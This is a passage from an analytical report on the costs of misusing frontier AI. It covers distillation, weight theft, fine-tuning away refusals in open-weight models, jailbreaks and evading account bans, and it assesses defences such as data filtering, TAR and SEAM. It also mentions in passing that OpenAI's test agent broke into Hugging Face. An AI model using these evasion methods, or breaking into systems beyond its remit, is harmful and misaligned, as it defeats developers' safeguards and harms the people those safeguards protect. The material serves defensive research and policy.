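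Querying the teacher probably costs more than training the student on its answers. At six cents each, Fable 5's launch price for a short exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $9 million. Companies using stolen keys or discounted resellers would pay less, though many of the exchanges were probably longer. Training requires about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Suppose the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and the student had 100 billion parameters. Training on all of them once would take

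6 × 100 billion × (151 million × 2,000) ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

which costs about $250,000 at the rates used earlier.

Anthropic argues in support of US export controls that restricting chips also restricts distillation, because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. The estimate suggests that chips are not the main obstacle to imitating a teacher's answers. They matter more for giving the student its general abilities beforehand and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Distillation can still help with reinforcement learning, since some of the accused companies allegedly used Claude to write practice tasks and grade answers.

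### Companies, governments and their replies

A Chinese company copying Claude is different from the Chinese government copying it. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

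The US government is interested partly because of who might later use the extracted abilities. Just Security argues that they could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Distillation would then be useful to the state even if the companies were acting for commercial reasons.

China's government denies the accusations. Its foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the commerce ministry said there was no actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry later called distillation a common and neutral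 technique, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The three that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang (2026), also of Global Times, when they reported on the June letter.

Several outside researchers were also sceptical when American officials claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled US models to build its Kimi K3. They objected that there was no evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report is much more specific, with dates, counts and numbers of accounts, but outsiders still can't check the underlying logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restraining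 competitors. However, the commerce ministry's defence of distillation as a technique doesn't address the alleged fraud.

The same investigation found state users who may not have known they were using Claude. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Someone who probably belonged to or worked with the Chinese military asked Claude to analyse surveillance footage of one person, thinking they were using Moonshot's Kimi. A DeepSeek customer working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry exposed live passwords for a government database.

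### Stealing the weights

A thief who steals the weights has the original model, not the imitation that distillation produces. Classifiers, account monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the stolen file. Refusal training is built into the weights, but further training can remove it. The developer also can't patch the stolen copy or see what anyone asks it.

A thief needs little hardware to use the model on a small scale. If the model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. Running those chips all year at $2 per H100-hour would cost about $280,000, compared with about $570 million for the hypothetical training run considered earlier. A government could easily afford to run such a model for a few hundred analysts even if it could not afford to train one.

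RAND's report on weight theft sets out five security levels, one for each of its five tiers of adversary. A developer at level 1 can probably stop an amateur, and one at level 2 can probably stop a lone professional. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and disgruntled employees, level 4 the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would require help from government security specialists. Its recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access and hardening the software that connects to them.

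Limiting how fast data can leave the developer's network can also help, because it gives the developer much more time to notice a theft. Sending a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about three months at 1 megabit per second.

A state's choice between stealing a model and jailbreaking it would depend on what it wants to do. An intelligence agency can easily afford a jailbreak that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and that may be enough for one operation. Stealing the weights takes far more preparation, but it gives the state permanent, private access to the model as it was at the time of the theft, without later improvements.

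### Money without chips

North Korea's hackers, for example, can obtain money much more easily than computing hardware. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

This sum is more than six times the budget of a tier 5 operation and almost what it cost to build Huawei's Horinger campus. At $2 per hour, it would pay for about 3 billion H100-hours, as much as Anthropic's December 2025 fleet could supply in 110 days.

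North Korea can't easily turn money into computing power. Sanctions and export controls stop it from buying advanced chips legally, and the big cloud companies can't knowingly serve it. Investigators can often trace stolen cryptocurrency, which makes large purchases risky. Front companies might manage to rent a few hundred chips, but a site with a hundred thousand would need a great deal of electricity and would be hard to hide from satellites.

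A government in this position can use someone else's model in place of its own hardware. A thousandth of the stolen money would buy about 100 million short exchanges at Fable 5's launch prices. The hard part would be keeping enough accounts open to run them.

The theft itself apparently needed little compute. According to Futurism (2026), Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. This suggests another reason to attack a foreign model, which may already have access to the systems a hacker wants to reach. A more powerful model on the hacker's own computers would not have that access.

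### What safeguards can do against a state

Zhipu's experience suggests that strong safeguards can protect a particular model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards made its attempts less effective. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu lost time and perhaps some quality, but it still got training data. One developer's safeguards can keep a capability from an attacker only while no rival offers something similar with weaker protection.

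Bans have a similar effect. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can close them together, and it can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. These measures force an organisation to keep buying or stealing new identities, which a large company or a state can keep doing for a long time.

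Classifiers can also miss state work because their developers designed them to stop other kinds of users. In two of the biology cases in Anthropic's September report, researchers on state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic intended, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. These researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned their accounts for evading its regional restrictions. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biology help only to users they have vetted.

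The US agencies have proposed a more covert measure, in which developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. That could spoil a large set of training data before the distiller noticed. But The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic faced the same objection when it hid one of Fable 5's safeguards. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Uren doubts that the US government's plans will frighten Chinese developers.

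Detection may be the more valuable result against a state. After discovering the Chinese espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. The hackers had already broken into several targets, but once warned, the victims could look for them and shut them out. A developer can give that warning only while the hackers are using its service.

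## What changes when anyone can download the model?

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can use the model without the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or bans, just as a thief could with a stolen copy. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the loss of these safeguards is permanent. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that people already have, control who uses them or take them back.

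An adversary with a private copy can also make as many attempts as their hardware allows. The developer would not see any of them, even in a search as conspicuous as UK AISI's automated jailbreak, which made 660,000 queries. The adversary can also use the copy to practise attacks on closed models, although many of those attacks do not carry over.

An adversary who downloads the model has to supply the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 H100s, which cost $32 per hour at the earlier rate of $2 each, so an amateur's $1,000 would keep it running for about 31 hours. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less before.

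Adversaries can also rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it, though that company may monitor them. UK AISI compared the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated corporate network using different models. At the developers' advertised prices, it cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What it costs to remove refusals

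A downloaded model comes with its refusal training, but a little further training can undo it. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Their attack worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Also in 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

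Published prices are scarce for the much larger models of 2025 and 2026, but the compute is easy to estimate. For a model with a trillion parameters and 10 million tokens of examples, the training formula used earlier for distillation gives

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which costs less than $90 at the rates used earlier. If the training ran at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, it would still cost less than $900.

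Engineering time is a bigger obstacle than compute. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI usually needs at least a few weeks to get a new open-weight model working with its fine-tuning software, and that the work requires a minimum number of chips. Three weeks of one engineer's time at $50 per hour would cost $6,000, far more than the compute. Gleave thinks this deters some people but won't stop capable, well-funded attackers.

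Attackers often don't need to fine-tune the model. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release, and Gleave said his team had never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one, while the best-defended closed models usually take them weeks. He attributes the difference partly to the extra kinds of attack that open weights allow. He also thinks open-weight developers have neglected refusal training methods that closed developers use, and that these methods would at least make open-weight models harder to break with prompts.

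Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show that better refusals would not be enough on their own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks and had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running their own copy can get around its refusals.

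Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the modified copy. If a copy takes three working weeks to make and a thousand people download it, that is about seven minutes of work per person. Many open-weight models already have public "uncensored" versions, and criminals have sold access to at least one such model.

### Teaching a model new skills

Removing a model's refusals gives an adversary access only to what the model already knows, but that is enough for many purposes. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models learn a lot of harmful information in their initial training, so attackers often fine-tune them to remove refusals rather than to add abilities. An adversary who needs more than the model knows has to find suitable training material and people who can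 judge the results.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. Before the release, it studied how much a well-funded adversary could gain from downloading the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played that role using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

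The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. To improve its knowledge of biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice would struggle to assemble. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

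Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally well overall.

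The model's hacking skills barely improved. The original model had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly or giving up on promising approaches. It never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

Repeated attempts might have achieved more than extra training. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An adversary privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

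The table compares these costs. The estimates use the $2 rate for an H100-hour and exclude labour.

| Goal | Model size | Computing cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals (Qi and colleagues, 2023) | not published for GPT-3.5 Turbo | under $0.20 | safety training compromised |
| Remove refusals (Lermen and colleagues, 2023) | up to 70 billion parameters | under $200 | safety training undone |
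| Remove refusals (estimate for 2026) | 1 trillion | $90–$900 | not tested |
| Add dangerous skills (Wallace and colleagues) | about 120 billion | assumed budget of at least $1 million | better at biology, little change in hacking |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published the limits of its tests. For example, the training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A patient adversary might have got more out of the model.

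The comparison with o3 is also out of date. By July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's general abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released several months after the gpt-oss study. Wallace and colleagues had warned about this kind of progress, in which a series of open-weight models, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a major step.

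### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. They also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two blocked terms.

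Filtering the training text used less than 1% as many FLOP as training the model. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $5,800. This cost depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be an even smaller share of the cost of training a larger model on the same text.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the original questions were too easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second test in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the second test and showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

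The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, in 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout. Earlier defences, which developers add after a model's initial training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

This is a big improvement, but the attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, which would cost roughly $70 at the H100 rate. The same amount of training on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $2,600, well within the $10,000 budget of a lone professional in RAND's tier 2. Gleave thinks restoring filtered knowledge would take at least millions of tokens, and perhaps hundreds of billions. At 100 billion tokens, the compute for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $860,000, nearly the whole budget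 of a tier 3 criminal group.

An adversary may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it back into the model. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, partly fixed this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it unaided, so the model may add little then.

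Partial filtering seems to do much less. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets it used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models then did about equally well on biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly, but their models were small. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains.

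Filtering is also less promising for hacking, because so much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. For example, writing a rootkit (hidden malicious software) is not very different from writing an operating system driver, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on Gleave's interview.

Gleave thinks developers have been slow to adopt filtering because they don't want to tamper with the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI plans to test filtering on larger models. He estimates that each run would cost about $100,000 for a small modern model and $2 million for one with 120 billion parameters, amounts a non-profit can afford.

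### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during a model's initial training. Other methods try to protect models that already have dangerous knowledge. TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. SEAM tries to ensure that a model fine-tuned to give harmful answers gets worse at everything else too.

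Kuo and colleagues tested both methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a simple attack that changes the parameters directly, without fine-tuning. The table shows how often harmful requests from two public benchmarks succeeded.

| Protection | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
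| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against this attack. TAR helped much more, though Kuo and colleagues report two conflicting success rates against it on a third benchmark, 33% and 77%. The attack had up to 96 variants, and the researchers counted a request as successful if any variant worked, which overstates how well a single attempt would do. But when they used only the variant that had worked best on a separate set of requests, it still succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests.

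They conclude that these methods suppress harmful knowledge without removing it. Their improved method, which includes the new attack in training, lowered success rates by only 10–20%. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test TAR because it requires a lot of compute, and because earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models write less fluently.

"Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge after a model has learned it, have similar weaknesses. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have undone some of the best by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, so an honest user could disable a safeguard by accident. For example, when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the dangerous biology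 did not change.

Poor testing has made some defences look stronger than they are. A fine-tuning attack may fail just because the tester chose the wrong training settings. *TamperBench* (2026) describes tests that try many settings for each combination of attack and model. In these tests, current defences of this kind largely failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such defences are still hard to evaluate reliably, even as major developers begin to use them.

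### How far behind are open-weight models?

Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, so a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from capable adversaries only until an open-weight model has it too. Estimates of this lag between closed and open models vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those whose questions aren't public.

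| Source | What it measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
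| *How far behind are open models?* | nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |

A reasonable current estimate is that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, but the gap may be larger than public tests suggest. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and the training data may include some of the questions. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

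It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's latest figure for hacking is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimates for general ability rose slightly over a similar period. None of these sources gives a separate figure for biology, where a long lag would be especially valuable.

An open-weight model can be dangerous before it matches the best models. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

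In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, could exploit the delay between when a security fix is published and when users receive it. The model used published fixes for the Firefox browser to develop attacks on versions that did not yet have them. It produced working attacks for six releases at about $1,000 each, which is the entire budget of an amateur in RAND's lowest tier of attackers.

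UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, when they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is not long for this. Gleave said he had heard of hospitals that take more than a year to update their operating systems. He also estimates that a developer needs about a year to get new safeguards ready for use. A developer that starts this work only after its model becomes dangerous may finish after an open-weight model has caught up.

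Developers of open-weight models can give defenders more time by delaying the release of the parameters. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. The two government institutes published their assessment on 23 July, which left at most four days to act on it. TechInformed later confirmed that Moonshot had released the parameters. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. During the delay, a developer can still watch how people misuse the model, fix weaknesses or cancel the release.

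### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. A company investigating a break-in can run one on its own computers without sending out confidential files. It can adapt the model to its own systems, and the developer can't change or retire its copy. It can also keep working when closed models refuse to help, as investigators had to do after OpenAI's test agent broke into Hugging Face. Low running costs also help, because a defender may need to check thousands of programs for flaws.

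Safety researchers also depend on access to parameters. UK AISI uses open-weight models for some of its research, and Gleave called them invaluable for FAR.AI's work. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could test the method and look for weaknesses. Much of what the public knows about how safeguards fail comes from experiments like these.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that restricting open-weight models would miss the real problem. It points out that Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Such services should be guarded carefully, but this doesn't make the two risks equal, because a company that runs one can inspect the training examples, test the modified model and close the customer's account.

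Gleave suggested a compromise based on recent research into confining dangerous abilities to one part of a model. A developer could publish the model without that part and give it only to trusted users, who could still run the complete model on their own hardware. The developer would have to choose those users carefully, because if one of them leaked the missing part, anyone could add it back.

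## Which adversary should set the defence target?

Any safeguard will fail against somebody, so a developer that chooses a defence target is also choosing which adversaries it expects to get through. The main options are to plan for the strongest adversary, the least-resourced adversary who could do severe harm, the adversary who gains most from the model, or a different adversary for each kind of harm.

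### The strongest adversary

A developer rarely knows who is attacking it, and a safeguard that stops an intelligence agency should also stop most weaker adversaries. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, both points seem to favour planning for the strongest conceivable adversary.

But no safeguard against prompts can meet that target. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Getting closer to the target also makes the model much worse for honest users, as Anthropic found with its first classifier prototype. And a state that can train its own model, or run a downloaded one, may need the defended model's help least.

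Someone who favours this target could reply that Vassilev proved only that a successful prompt exists, not that anyone can find it quickly or without the developer noticing. A developer could plan for the strongest plausible adversary and try to make the search too slow or too conspicuous even for a state. This approach works better for protecting weights than for stopping misuse. A state with thousands of accounts can spread its prompts among ordinary traffic, while a thief has to get a very large file out of a guarded network.

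### The cheapest adversary who could do severe harm

Far more people can spend $1,000 than $1 million, and a developer has some control over the cost of breaking its model. The developer could identify the least-resourced person who could do severe harm with the model's help, then make a jailbreak cost more than that person can afford. This target is easy to test because a red-teamer can work within that person's budget and time. It also becomes more demanding as models improve, since a more capable model lets less skilled people do severe harm.

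The price of a jailbreak is only part of the cost of an attack. A person with $300 may be able to break a model but have no laboratory, materials or way to launder stolen money. Safeguards just strong enough to stop the capable adversary with the smallest budget will let through a group with ten times as much money.

The phrase "who could do severe harm" deals with the first problem. Almost anyone can send fraudulent emails, but the adversary with the fewest resources who could release a biological weapon might be a small trained team. The second problem remains. There are fewer rich groups than poor individuals, and police and intelligence agencies probably watch the rich groups more closely, but a developer can't control how well those agencies do this.

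### The adversary who gains most

Only harm that would not have happened without a model can be attributed to it, so a developer could concentrate on the adversaries whose abilities the model improves most over their next-best tool. This would spare honest users from restrictions on information that adversaries can easily get elsewhere.

However, "gains most" is ambiguous. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 0.001% to 0.01%, and a trained team's from 1% to 2%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the team's only doubles, but the team gains about 110 times as many percentage points. Uplift is also hard to measure, and it changes whenever someone releases a better open-weight model.

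A developer can remove the ambiguity by using the absolute gain and multiplying it by the harm that would follow. The measurement problem is harder to solve, but even a rough estimate can rule out some adversaries. For example, a state with its own leading model gains almost nothing from using someone else's to write phishing emails.

### A different adversary for each harm

People who commit fraud have different skills, budgets and alternatives from people who want a biological weapon. Classifiers make it practical to treat the two groups differently, because a developer can set the strictness of each classifier separately. Anthropic already does this to some extent. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, scams or cryptocurrency theft, but other classifiers cover some of these activities. Within cybersecurity, Anthropic prohibits uses such as ransomware, which help attackers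 far more than defenders, and allows uses such as debugging and log analysis.

Some of FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked in several domains, so a weak safeguard in one domain may help an adversary get past the safeguard in another. An adversary can also split a dangerous project into questions that belong to less protected subjects. A developer can reduce these risks by giving every domain a minimum level of protection and adding more where the harm would be worst, but it then has more classifiers to maintain, and each adds its own errors.

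### A worked example

The effect of each choice is easier to see with numbers. The expected extra harm from one group of adversaries in a year is

expected extra harm = *N* × *b* × *u* × *H*

where *N* is the number of adversaries who try, *b* is the chance that each breaks through the safeguards, *u* is the uplift (the increase in their chance of completing an attack) and *H* is the harm from one completed attack. Every number in the table is invented.

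| Harm | Adversary | *N* | *b* | *u* | *H* | Expected extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | individuals | 100,000 | 50% | 5% | $10,000 | $25 million |
| Fraud | criminal groups | 100 | 90% | 10% | $1 million | $9 million |
| Cyberattack | individuals | 10,000 | 5% | 0.1% | $10 million | $5 million |
| Cyberattack | criminal groups | 100 | 30% | 5% | $50 million | $75 million |
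| Cyberattack | states | 10 | 90% | 1% | $200 million | $18 million |
| Biological weapon | novices | 100 | 5% | 0.001% | $100 billion | $5 million |
| Biological weapon | small trained teams | 5 | 20% | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Biological weapon | state programmes | 2 | 90% | 0.01% | $100 billion | $18 million |

With these numbers, the developer should worry most about individuals for fraud, criminal groups for cyberattacks and small trained teams for biological weapons. Planning for the strongest adversary would address only $18 million of the $98 million from cyberattacks. Planning for the adversary with the highest uplift would be right for cyberattacks and biological weapons but wrong for fraud, because each individual gets less uplift than a criminal group but there are a thousand times as many individuals.

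A developer should also consider how far it can reduce each risk. Reducing the criminal groups' chance of breaking through from 30% to 15% would prevent $37.5 million of expected harm from cyberattacks. Reducing the states' chance from 90% to 80% would prevent only $2 million and would probably be harder.

The biology rows are the least certain. If the uplift for novices were 0.02% instead of 0.001%, novices would pose as large a risk as the trained teams, and no experiment on a realistic number of people could distinguish those two figures. The harm could also be much greater than assumed, and at $10 trillion per attack, every biology row would exceed every row for fraud and cyberattacks. A developer can check its fraud estimates against thousands of real cases a year, but it can't check its biology estimates this way because, in this example, the trained teams would complete only one extra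 attack every thousand years.

### What the policies say about misuse

Developers' policies mostly follow the fourth approach, with a different adversary for each dangerous ability. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July. It sets out what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to show once its models have certain abilities. The table covers three of these abilities.

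| Ability of the model | Adversaries that safeguards should stop | Protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | individuals and relatively small teams | precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing scarce experts in developing novel ones | well-resourced and well-staffed groups | roughly RAND's security level 4 |
| Automating research in key fields, such as AI itself | all users, including teams backed by leading states | roughly level 4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

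These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them if other developers don't. Its own plan is less demanding. For known weapons, it will maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, bug bounties and access controls. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. But Anthropic has said that its ASL-3 standard for preventing misuse mainly concerns adversaries "with relatively modest resources and expertise". Unless it goes beyond its stated minimum, it will be relying on safeguards designed mainly for those adversaries to stop well-resourced ones.

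OpenAI and Google DeepMind also distinguish between adversaries in biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold at meaningful help for "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known threats. Its Critical threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) refers to actors with low to medium resources.

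For cyberattacks, the companies' thresholds vary more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' thresholds as of January. Amazon's refers to a "moderately skilled" person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. OpenAI's is based on whether the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and doesn't name an adversary. Meta's also describes outcomes, including widespread economic damage from scams, which Anthropic leaves outside Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

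The Frontier Model Forum found that the frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced hackers might use a model, although such hackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's policy is a partial exception, since its highest threshold covers low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. The Forum suggests that the immediate benefit to highly skilled hackers may be smaller. It also leaves open how to compare a small improvement for many novices with a large one for a single group. The worked example compares them by multiplying and adding, which is possible only because it assumes every value.

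The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the damage those actors could do. The Code therefore covers both novices and experts, but it doesn't specify a budget or skill level that safeguards have to withstand. None of these policies does, so outsiders can't easily test whether a developer has met its own target.

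### Separate targets for theft and misuse

The EU code is more specific about security. Developers that sign it must state which adversaries their security measures are meant to stop, including malicious insiders and non-state outsiders. Which users the safeguards should stop is a separate question.

When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it aimed its misuse safeguards at universal jailbreaks and its security measures at thieves not backed by a state. That month it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the security target. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible.

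That reasoning doesn't apply to novel weapons. If one well-resourced team could do catastrophic harm, a single theft might be enough, and it would matter little whether anyone else had access. This helps explain why Anthropic recommends much stronger security at the higher threshold. Anthropic adds that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible adversaries not bound by credible industry-wide safety rules. Developers bound by such rules would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

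Even level 4, which RAND designed to withstand standard operations by intelligence agencies, would not be enough against some of the adversaries Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic says it will fund ambitious research into security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", which suggests it doesn't yet know how to stop them.

Distillation is hard to classify as either theft or misuse, because the adversary never accesses the weights and most of its queries may be harmless. A developer could meet its targets for both theft and misuse and still let an adversary copy much of what the weights contain.

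### Novices, experts and biological weapons

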